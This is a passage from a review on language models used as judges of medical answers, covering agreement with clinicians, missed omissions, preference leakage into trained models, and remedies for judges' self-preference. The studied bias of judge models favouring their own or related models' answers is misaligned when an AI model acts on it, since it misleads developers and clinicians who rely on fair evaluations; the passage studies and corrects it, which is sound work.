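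The panel was less reliable at classifying the kind of refusal the doctor gave. The two physicians labeled 5 and 10 of the 95 conversations as "avoidance", while the panel labeled none that way. The panel labeled 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 47 and 42, so it probably counted most of the evasive doctors as having refused properly.

The majority vote is part of the reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash put 7 conversations in the avoidance category, about as many as the physicians did, but the other two judges never used that category, so Gemini was always outvoted. Peng and colleagues point out that this barely affects their main result, how often models give in. It would matter more for preference labels, because a doctor who changes the subject could get the same label as one who explains why a scan isn't needed.

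### Choosing the better answer

Other tests measure something closer to a preference. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations in which a model explains a patient's care after discharge from hospital. A nurse and a physician each chose between two models' outputs in 49 cases. The kappa for agreement was 0.715 between the two clinicians and 0.591 between them and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.

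The two experts agreed in 42 of 49 cases (85.7%), and the judge matched the experts in 39 (79.6%). A difference of three cases could easily be due to chance. The judge also had a different task from the experts, because it gave ratings that Yao and colleagues combined and compared with the experts' choices. The test supports using the judge for rough comparisons between models, but it is too small to show whether the judge is worse than a clinician.

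Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran a larger test with data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write difficult cases and compare two models' answers. They kept 576 pairs on which all the clinicians who compared the answers, usually two, gave the same overall verdict. Gemma 4 31B gave that verdict on 76% of the pairs, and on 86% of those where it and the clinicians picked a winner.

These are good results on easy cases. No judge can agree with every clinician when the clinicians disagree about a pair, so leaving those pairs out raises the judge's score. It also means that agreement among clinicians can't serve as a baseline for the judge, because only pairs on which they all agreed were kept.

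The clinicians had also compared many of the answers on five separate qualities, and they sometimes disagreed. This allows a fairer comparison of a judge's agreement with a clinician against the agreement between two clinicians. The table shows kappa for Gemma.

| Quality | Judge and a clinician | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |
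| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Fit with the clinical setting | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Gemma did about as well as a clinician on the first three qualities and clearly less well on the other two. On safety, the judge's agreement with clinicians is 0.20 when one clinician at a time is the reference, compared with 0.306 between clinicians. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the judge matches clinicians about as well as they match each other, but they compare the 0.306, which includes clinicians who disagreed, with the judge's 0.311 on pairs where the clinicians were unanimous.

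If most answers are equally safe, that skew could explain why both kappas for safety are low, but not why the judge's is lower than the clinicians'. The clinicians' kappa of 0.31 is also a problem, because a developer who wants safety labels would first have to establish what clinicians mean by safety.

### When the people aren't clinicians

A study of Korean health check-ups is easy to mistake for evidence about clinicians. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, compared two versions of a system that explains test results. For 120 questions, two people chose the better answer, and they agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.810. Four judges agreed with them less well:

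| Judge | Kappa with first person | Kappa with second person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Both people worked in quality assurance for the company that developed the system, and neither had clinical training. Kim and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't establish clinical validity. The high agreement between the two people may partly reflect a shared idea of what the company's product should do. The judges scored answers one at a time and chose between them directly only when the scores tied, so some of their shortfall may come from the difference in task.

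Length may account for some of the agreement. The version that used several agents wrote answers a third longer on average, and the two people preferred it in 67% and 68% of cases. On the 22 questions with answers of similar length, these figures fell to 59% and 50%. With so few questions, the drop could be chance. But if people and judges both favour longer answers, they will often agree even when neither has assessed the medicine, and a high kappa can't rule this out.

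The study gives some information about which qualities are easy to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with a kappa of 0.83 on whether the numbers in an answer matched the patient's records, but only 0.46 on usefulness and 0.47 on medical safety. They gave the same safety score 89.6% of the time because nearly all the answers got the same one, so the safety kappa is weak evidence about the few answers that might have been unsafe.

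### Finding what an answer leaves out

In each of the tests so far, the judge had something specific to look for. Omissions are harder to detect because the judge first has to identify what advice the answer should have included. DeLucia and colleagues, whose comparison of reasons appeared earlier, also tested whether judges could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones.

Their better dataset was MedExpert, a set of 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed what each answer left out and how much harm each omission could do. The 34% of answers with at least one omission of moderate or worse potential harm counted as incomplete. Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training) rated the answers on several kinds of scale.

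DeLucia and colleagues scored the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. On MedExpert, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, so the judges did little better than chance, and biomedical training didn't help.

A judge can look useful simply because it flags most answers, as GPT-5 Mini did with a five-point scale for potential harm. It flagged 93% of the incomplete answers, but only 35% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, compared with 34% of all answers. A clinic could not use such a judge to decide which answers need a clinician's attention, because clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

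Results were somewhat better on 1,281 HealthBench answers, with AUCs up to 0.66, but the reference there is weaker because no clinician judged whether the answers were complete. GPT-4.1 checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria, and DeLucia and colleagues counted it as incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of them, regardless of how important the unmet criteria were.

Giving judges examples of clinicians' ratings mostly made them flag more answers as incomplete, and hardly improved their ability to tell which answers were incomplete. On a three-point scale, the examples raised Llama's F1 for finding incomplete HealthBench answers from 0.07 to 0.61. But across the 12 combinations of judge, scale and dataset, AUC rose by less than 0.02 on average. A developer could correct a judge that is too lenient by moving the cut-off, but not one that gives complete and incomplete answers nearly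 the same scores.

### Who writes the checklist?

Judges using a checklist did much better on HealthBench than on MedExpert. On HealthBench, they received the clinicians' own criteria and had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93. On MedExpert, they first had to write the criteria themselves, with two HealthBench questions as examples, and their AUCs were 0.50 or 0.51.

DeLucia and colleagues exclude the HealthBench checklist result as circular, because GPT-4.1 had made the reference verdicts by applying the same criteria. The result therefore shows only that models apply a given checklist in much the same way as each other. But physicians provided the reference in the Japanese test, and its result suggests that models also apply checklists much as physicians do. Together with the failure on MedExpert, this suggests that judges can use a clinician's checklist but can't yet replace the clinician who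 writes it. A direct test would be to have clinicians write criteria for the MedExpert questions and see whether the same judges then find the omissions.

The judges' explanations also differed from the clinicians'. When a judge passed an answer that a clinician had found incomplete, its explanation showed no sign of the clinician's concern in 49–77% of cases, depending on the scale. When a judge failed an answer that the clinician had accepted, the reason was usually (50–81% of cases) a gap that the clinician considered optional. Even when both marked an answer as incomplete, their reasons had nothing in common in 30.2% of cases and only partly overlapped in another 45.2%.

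With examples, the judge missed fewer omissions entirely but more often detected an omission and wrongly rated it as minor. The second error's share of the missed cases rose by 27 percentage points with the three-point scale and 13 with the five-point scale. A judge may therefore learn to look for missing warnings without learning which ones are urgent.

These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also classified the reasons, guided by 20 examples that two of the researchers had labelled. Clinicians may also differ from one another in their reasons. In the case about lifting weights during pregnancy, a second clinician might have shared the judge's concern about conditions that rule out exercise. To show how far the judges fall short of a clinician, the researchers would need to measure how well one clinician's list of omissions predicts another's.

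### Which judgments carry over?

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of 49 healthcare studies. Judges' agreement with people was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as checking clinical documents, 0.64 to 0.79 for less structured ones, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges combine several measures of agreement, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but the order of the three kinds of task is consistent with the tests above.

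Low agreement between a judge and clinicians on a complex task may reflect disagreement among the clinicians themselves rather than a fault in the judge. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, a panel of models had an agreement of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

The evidence that judges' labels match clinicians' is strongest for narrow, observable criteria. Judges agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other on whether an answer meets a written criterion or whether a doctor agreed to an unnecessary scan. For overall quality, judges often agree with clinicians when one answer is clearly better, but there is little evidence about closer pairs. Judges do badly at finding omissions, though without a second clinician for comparison, it isn't clear how much of this is due to the judge.

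Whether judges match clinicians on urgency is the least settled question. The judges' lower agreement on safety and their tendency to dismiss omissions as minor both suggest they are weak at judging urgency, but neither test measured this separately by asking clinicians and judges how soon a patient needs care. For the postpartum question, a developer could avoid some of the uncertainty by having a clinician write the criterion on urgent help in advance, so that the judge only has to check whether the answer meets it.

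### How often does anyone check?

Many published medical judges have had little or no comparison with clinicians. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts. The other 36 had a median of three experts, some of them graduate students. Six studies didn't state the experts' credentials. With one or two experts, researchers can rarely tell whether a disagreement comes from the judge's error or an expert's personal standard.

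Even fewer studies tested for bias. Thirty-six reported no bias tests, three tested whether the order of answers mattered, and two tested self-preference. Yet 36 studies used GPT models as judges, and 27 of those used judges from no other model family. Li and colleagues warn that GPT judges may make the same medical mistakes as the GPT models they evaluate.

A GPT judge is also not necessarily the best available. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the unanimous clinicians on MOOVE less often than any of the other five judges tested, all of them smaller open-weight models. When both the judge and the clinicians picked a winner, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians 74% of the time, compared with 83–86% for the others. All the judges had to answer without reasoning first, which may understate Sol's ability. GPT-6.1 Sol also came last of the nine set-ups in the Japanese test, at 0.795. But GPT-5 Mini was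 better than the two open-weight judges at finding incomplete answers, so a developer would need to test judges on the task they will be used for.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review covering 134 studies, is more favourable. It found that judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, with large differences between tasks. That finding can include only the studies that reported a comparison with people. Researchers may be more likely to report one when it went well, so the judges that nobody checked could easily be worse.

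## What do models trained on judge labels inherit?

A model trained on a judge's labels picks up some of the judge's preferences along with its knowledge. The effect seems to be small when the judge only labels other models' answers, and much larger when the judge also writes the answers that the new model learns from. Most of the direct evidence comes from general chat. In medicine, developers have started to train on preference labels from models, but almost nobody has measured what the trained models inherit.

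### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good medical answers, and one answer in each pair includes a list of symptoms. The judge picks the answer with the list 60% of the time, while clinicians have no preference.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore give an answer about 0.41 extra points for having a list. If the developer then uses reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty of strength β, and training reaches its theoretical optimum,

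odds of a list after training = odds before × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the model originally put lists in half its answers, the odds of a list were 1 to 1. With β at 0.1, they rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of the new model's answers contain a list. With a stronger penalty, β at 0.5, the share is 69%. DPO has the same theoretical optimum, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

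The developer then has the same judge compare the new model (with β at 0.1) with the old one. The new model wins about 55% of the time, although clinicians would call it a tie. A different judge with the same bias would show the same apparent improvement. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and real answers differ in many ways, but the example shows why a bias too small to notice in the labels can be obvious in the model.

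Medical mistakes can spread in the same way. If the judge and the model in training share an error, the judge rewards it, and each round of training makes the error more likely. Li, Akhtar and colleagues make this argument in their review of 49 healthcare studies, but none of those studies measured the effect.

### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested the last step of this path, in which a judge evaluates a model that learned from the judge itself or from one of its relatives. They call the learner a student, and they distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that produced the student's training data:

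- Same model: the judge produced the data itself.
- Inheritance: one of the two models was developed from the other, either by further training or by learning from its outputs.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes from one series or developer, such as two GPT models.

In the main experiment, Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Mistral 7B and a copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because the data for that training often includes other models' outputs. The same three models then judged the trained copies against each other on the 500 difficult questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0.

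The preference leakage score compares how two teachers judge the same contest between their students. For each student,

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

and the score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o says its student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time, while Gemini says GPT-4o's student wins only 40% of the time. The average for GPT-4o's student is 50%, so its excess is 10 / 50, or 20%. Gemini's student has the same excess, so the score is 20%.

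In an even contest like this one, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points, but it exaggerates the gap when one student is much better. If the weaker student gets 20% of the wins from its own teacher and 10% from the other judge, the score is again about 20%, although the judges differ by only 10 points.

These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
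|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Better student models can't explain the large scores, because both judges read the same answers. But the score measures only how much the two judges disagree, not which one is wrong, and it would be zero if both had the same bias.

That makes the last row hard to interpret. GPT-4o and Llama may be unbiased towards their students, or they may prefer the same kind of answer. All the large scores involve Gemini, which would fit the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, a developer who trains a model on Llama's answers and then uses GPT-4o as an outside judge could keep most of the bias. GPT-4o's verdicts comparing Llama's student with Gemini's would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a judge that shares Llama's preferences should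 favour Llama's student.

### Answers pass on more than labels do

Li, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds of training data and other judges, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| What the student learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
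| Answers by another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Answers by a model from a different series in the judge's family | 2.8% |
| The judge's preference labels | 5.2% |
| Four of the judge's answers shown in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

The judge's preferences carried over almost fully through an intermediate model. If a developer trained a model on answers from a small open model, without knowing that GPT-4o had written the small model's training data, the newly trained model would still have an advantage when GPT-4o was the judge.

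The results for model families are less clear. The judges from a different series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were older and weaker than the teachers. A judge that often guesses will show little preference for anything, so the 2.8% could reflect poor judging as well as different preferences. Current models may also have more in common with other models in their family, as the medical rankings in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggested.

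The 5.2% figure is the most relevant to preference labels. Li, Sun and colleagues first trained the students on instructions and answers written by people. They then collected two responses to each prompt in a new set, had each teacher choose the better one, and trained the students on those choices with DPO. If two students are evenly matched, a score of 5.2% means that one judge gives a student about 52.6% of the wins and the other gives it 47.4%. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval score could easily be chance.

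Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that training on pairs makes a model less likely to memorise its data. A simpler reason may be that two judges reading the same pair of responses usually choose the same one, so their students learn from mostly identical labels, whereas answers the judges write themselves can differ in every sentence.

The small score is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse preference labels, but it comes from a single round of training. Some developers have the judge label the trained model's new answers and then train on those labels too, so the bias could grow with each round. Many also use one strong model both to write example answers and to label preferences, so their models would inherit its preferences from both the examples and the labels.

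Li, Sun and colleagues replaced part of the training set with answers from people or from a mixture of other models, leaving between 10% and 70% from the judge. The score rose with the judge's share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared. In a separate test of student size, they found the highest scores in the smallest students. They think small models may learn mainly the features that recur in every answer, such as format.

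### Why an outside judge can miss it

A developer who avoids self-preference by choosing a judge that didn't write the answers can still have preference leakage. The evaluation doesn't show which model's outputs the student was trained on, and most developers don't disclose their training data, so other people can't easily check.

The judges can't identify their own students. They were right 41–53% of the time when asked whether a single answer came from their student, and 30–52% of the time when given a pair of answers. Yet a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students do have distinctive styles. A judge can apparently favour such a style without knowing where it came from, as the familiarity explanation of self-preference predicts.

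To find the features responsible, Li, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing distinctive style, format or wording one at a time while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available by then.

| Judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
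| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

They conclude that style and format matter most and that wording matters little. The second row supports this, but in the first row changing the wording removed over a third of the score. Any rewrite by a single model also makes the two students' answers more alike, so part of each reduction may not come from the feature in the column heading.

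None of these scores shows that the judges' preferences are wrong. Li, Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4's choices against existing human preferences, using pairs in which one answer came from a related model such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The share of pairs in which GPT-4 chose the related model's answer but people preferred the other was 17.8 points higher than the share in which the reverse happened. This is better evidence of bias, though a judge from another developer might have made similar mistakes if, for instance, the related models wrote longer answers.

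The effect on public rankings is uncertain. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked one place higher. Such small differences in four models could have many causes.

Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and higher for writing and programming. Much medical advice can be phrased and organised in several acceptable ways, so its leakage may be closer to that of writing and programming, but the experiments didn't test medical questions separately.

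### A medical system trained on model-made preferences

Google's AMIE is a research system that talks to patients by text and plans their treatment over several visits. It's a useful medical case because its developers used model-made data at several stages and then had physicians evaluate the result. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, explain how they trained the part that talks to the patient:

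1. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained it on simulated conversations between doctors and patients, along with real medical dialogues, medical questions and summaries of health records.
2. They trained a reward model on pairwise preferences from both people and language models. The preferences covered replies to patients, recommendations for managing a case, and other tasks.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train the dialogue model further.

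A model's preferences could enter through the simulated conversations in the first step or the preference labels in the second. The results in *Preference Leakage* suggest that the conversations would influence style more, because the dialogue model learns to reproduce them directly.

Palepu and colleagues also used automated evaluation to design the part of the system that plans treatment, choosing its prompts, its reasoning structure and how much guideline text it processes at once (about six guidelines on average). Any bias in that evaluation could affect the finished system without appearing in a preference dataset, so checking the labels alone could miss it.

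In the main test of the finished system, trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits, and consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then judged the treatment plans. AMIE's management reasoning was at least comparable to that of the 21 primary care physicians, and its choices of treatments and investigations were more precise.

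A judge model's preferences can explain the specialists' ratings only if the specialists share them. But the study compared the whole system with physicians, so it doesn't show how much the model-generated preference labels contributed, or whether they made some answers worse. The developers could test this by training one version on the human preferences alone and having the same specialists compare it with the full version.

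### Small medical datasets and uncertain experts

Google could collect preferences from people and models, but most developers have few medical labels of any kind. Zhao, Bai and Zhao tried to get more out of a small set of labels in two papers, both using questions from iCliniq, an online medical consultation service.

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to judge which of two answers was better. For each labelled pair, the model produced several judgments with reasons, without seeing the label. Judgments that matched the label counted as accepted and the others as rejected. The method paired every accepted judgment with every rejected one, so two accepted and three rejected judgments gave six training examples.

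Training also gave more weight to pairs in which the model had been confident, as measured by low perplexity. The most heavily weighted pairs combined a confident judgment that matched the label with a confident one that contradicted it.

This gets more training out of each label, including the wrong ones. If a label is wrong, all six examples train the model to prefer the wrong judgments, and the ones the model was most sure about get the most weight. The method adds reasoning to the labels but no new information about which answer is medically better.

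After training on 3,000 pairs, the *GFRIEND* model agreed with 83% of the labels on 500 test pairs. GPT-4o agreed with 81%, a difference of ten pairs that could be chance. The gains over other small models were much larger. Llama 3 8B agreed with 51% before this training, a conventional reward model trained on the same number of pairs agreed with 68%, and three existing trained judges agreed with 60–65%. So a small model can learn most of the standard behind a few thousand labels, but this is useful only if the standard is right.

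The full method scored 83.9%, but removing either of two parts brought it below the conventional reward model's 68.5%. It scored 66.2% without the weighting and 67.9% without the sampled judgments, which makes the method's success harder to explain. The two parts may depend on each other, but the gap is large enough that the test should be repeated on another dataset.

It's unclear whose medical standard the model learned. The dataset section of *GFRIEND* describes how the researchers filtered the questions, removed duplicates and arranged the data into accepted and rejected answers, but it doesn't identify who chose the accepted ones. If doctors wrote most of the accepted answers and a model wrote most of the rejected ones, the judge could have done well by recognising how doctors write.

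*GEM* (2025), the second paper by the same three researchers, gives more detail on the labels but leaves much the same doubt. It also used 3,500 iCliniq pairs, again with 3,000 for training, so the two test sets may overlap. The researchers had the pairs labelled "via experts or heuristic signals" for qualities such as agreement with medical guidelines, but the results table lists the labels as "medical-expert preferences". A heuristic could be as simple as a preference for longer or more polite answers, so the share of labels that came from experts matters a great deal.

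*GEM* reached 78.2% agreement with these labels, compared with 72.5% for a reward model combined with reinforcement learning and 70.1% for DPO. After some initial training on the labels, the model wrote up to five answers with step-by-step reasoning for each question and scored them itself:

score = −(uncertainty about the final answer) + λ × (average uncertainty at the most uncertain steps)

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is high when the model assigns similar probabilities to many possible next words. λ sets the weight of the formula's second part. The formula rewards high entropy during the reasoning and low entropy in the conclusion. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

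In the researchers' example, about whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, an answer that wrongly said yes scored 0.22, while one that reviewed the evidence and said no scored 0.67. But the formula measures only how sure the model is. An answer that goes back and forth between two diagnoses and ends firmly on the wrong one can score as highly as one that ends on the right one. The model being trained is in effect its own judge, so its confident errors can become part of its training.

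Agreement with held-out labels can't reveal this problem in either paper, because the training and test labels came from the same source. In a stronger test, clinicians who didn't make the labels would compare the trained models' answers.

### Has any of this training improved care?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues classified only three of their 49 studies as using a judge's scores to guide training. They report that none of the three showed better clinical endpoints, the results that matter for patients or their care. It isn't clear that any of the three trained a model on a judge's labels.

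The largest is a Vietnamese study of health communication by Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). Its abstract describes fine-tuning three open models on about 337,000 prompts with one response each, taken from existing datasets, Vietnamese medical forums and medical textbooks. It mentions a judge only as one of three ways to evaluate the results. The review instead describes the study as reinforcement learning from AI feedback on about 337,000 preference pairs, with no human check of the judge, although another table in the review lists it under supervised fine-tuning.

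The Vietnamese study can still illustrate the risk at the evaluation stage. According to the review, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model in 89.5% of comparisons, and no clinicians checked its verdicts. Preference leakage could explain some of that margin if a model related to the judge helped turn the textbooks into training examples, but it would explain much less if people wrote nearly all the responses.

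The second study fine-tuned a model on 6,369 reports about cardiac well-being, but the review found too little detail on how the judge was used in training. The third tested open models for clinical documentation in German hospitals, and its title describes it as a model evaluation study. Confusingly, the review's table of training methods lists three other studies under DPO and reinforcement learning, including one that trained the judge itself.

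The review also omits at least two relevant projects, AMIE and one by Qi, Shi and colleagues (2025), who set out to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback to improve summaries of chest CT reports. The review's finding rests on three studies, at least one of which seems to have used its judge only for evaluation, so it doesn't show that training on judge labels fails to help patients.

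## What reduces self-preference, and how can labels be checked before use in a new domain?

Several methods reduce self-preference, but none shows whether a judge's labels are correct in a new domain. Checking that requires expert labels on a sample from the domain, often several hundred. A judge's labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed, but rarely by more than half.

### Choosing and screening the judge

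The most direct remedy is to use a judge that is unrelated to the models it evaluates. Switching judges takes little effort, but the developer has to know what went into each model's training data to rule out preference leakage. Even an unrelated judge may make the same mistakes as the models it evaluates.

A developer can also measure the bias of several candidate judges before choosing one. Yang and colleagues measured the self-preference of 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. They also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, but only three of them, DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B, had a self-preference within 8 percentage points of zero. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 23 points, so a developer has to repeat the test for each new version.

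This screening is cheap but rough. Yang and colleagues had two models score 2,000 answers to find equally good ones, which cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. With 100 pairs, a judge's accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 80% cut-off can't reliably separate a judge at 78% from one at 82%. Two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored close to 50%, which may reflect the test format more than their ability.

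### Comparing one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt that requires the judge to pick the better of two answers on each of five criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three is preferred. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five specific decisions.

In four judges that had strongly favoured themselves, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 70%, from 31 points to about 9. Self-preference in the other three fell by an average of only 10–19%, depending on how the 31.5% was calculated. Having the judges reason step by step instead sometimes raised their self-preference slightly.

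The method also works with closed models, and its main drawback is that the judge has to write a longer response. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. But this measure of self-preference counts only cases where a judge picks its own answer in both orders. If the new prompt made close verdicts flip more often when the answers swapped places, the measured bias would fall even if the judge still leaned towards its own answers.

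The vote is a problem for medical answers because accuracy is only one of the five decisions. An answer with a dangerous error could win on depth, logic and clarity. A developer could let accuracy overrule the other four decisions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Adjusting ratings without human labels

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts how much each verdict counts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and judge one another's answers. They then turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

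change = K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed at 32. If two models have the same rating, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points.

UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and replace the result of 1 or 0 with a value in between. It might set K to 10 and the result to 0.7, so that the winner gains only 2 points. The network's input is how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. Training adjusts the network until each judge's ratings are close to the average of all ten judges' ratings, so it needs no human labels.

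Before the correction, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings (GPT-4o) to 90% above them (GLM-4-Flash). These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Elo ratings matter, as with Bradley-Terry scores. The same bias would give a different percentage if the ratings started from another number.

The percentages also don't separate self-preference from poor judging. On a second set of 100 prompts, GLM-4-Flash's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the judges' average, so they differed from the other judges' ratings on much more than its own answers.

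On those 100 prompts, which were not in the network's training data, UDA narrowed the range of self-preference from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4%. The judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89. UDA may still help a developer who can run only one judge, because the trained network needs only that judge's verdicts and the answers that judge wrote itself.

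Agreement among judges is a risky target for training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that UDA could also reinforce a bias most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

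### Changing the judge's internal activations

A developer can modify an open-weight judge's internal activations while it computes a verdict. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Mirror* on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They averaged the activations over biased verdicts and over unbiased ones, and used the difference as a "steering vector". Adding this vector to the activations during a new comparison should move the judge away from biased verdicts. In a second version, they found the vector by optimisation, adjusting it until biased verdicts changed.

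Three outside models decided which summary was better. The table shows how often each intervention changed the judge's verdict. An ideal intervention would change every verdict in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

| Intervention | Wrongly preferred its own | Rightly preferred its own | Rightly preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
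| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning about self-preference in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Three of the four vectors corrected 97% of the judge's wrong preferences for its own summaries, but they also reversed 47–93% of the right ones. The averaged vectors seem mostly to have made the judge pick the other summary, whichever was better. If the three kinds of verdict were equally common, none of the vectors would have made the judge more accurate overall, while fine-tuning would have raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning may have had an advantage because it trained on examples of all three kinds.

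The study covers one small judge and mainly one task, and some of the wrong self-preferences may be ordinary mistakes that the judge would have made no matter who wrote the summary. Two of its authors, Roytburg and Bozoukov, later helped develop the control that uses stand-in answers. That control could show how much of the vectors' effect has to do with authorship.

Researchers have tested three remedies for self-preference using measures designed to separate it from judge error. The remedies are comparing one quality at a time, using panels of judges, and step-by-step reasoning, which had mixed results. Tests of paraphrasing only partly separate self-preference from judge error, and the tests of UDA and steering don't separate them.

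### Checking a judge against local experts

A developer who wants labels for, say, postpartum questions can compare the judge with experts on a sample:

1. Draw pairs at random from the questions that need labels, with answers from the models under comparison, and keep the difficult ones.
2. Have at least two experts, and preferably three, label each pair independently, without the authors' names and with the answers in random order. Decide in advance how to settle disagreements. Keep the original votes too, to measure how often the experts agree with each other.
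3. Run the judge on the same pairs, with the same prompt and settings as for the full dataset.
4. For each pairing of models A and B, calculate how often the judge picks A when experts prefer A, and how often it picks A when experts prefer B.
5. Use these two rates to correct the judge's result on the full dataset.

Suppose a judge prefers model A in 62% of all pairs. On the expert sample, it picks A in 90% of pairs where experts prefer A and in 30% of pairs where they prefer B. Its error rate is therefore higher when experts prefer B (30%) than when they prefer A (10%). Self-preference would produce this pattern if the judge had written A's answers, but so would a general preference for A's length or style.

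If θ is the share of pairs in which experts prefer A, the judge's 62% is made up of correct and incorrect choices of A:

0.62 = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.62 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.53

Experts would therefore prefer A in about 53% of pairs, and most of A's apparent lead comes from the judge's errors. The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

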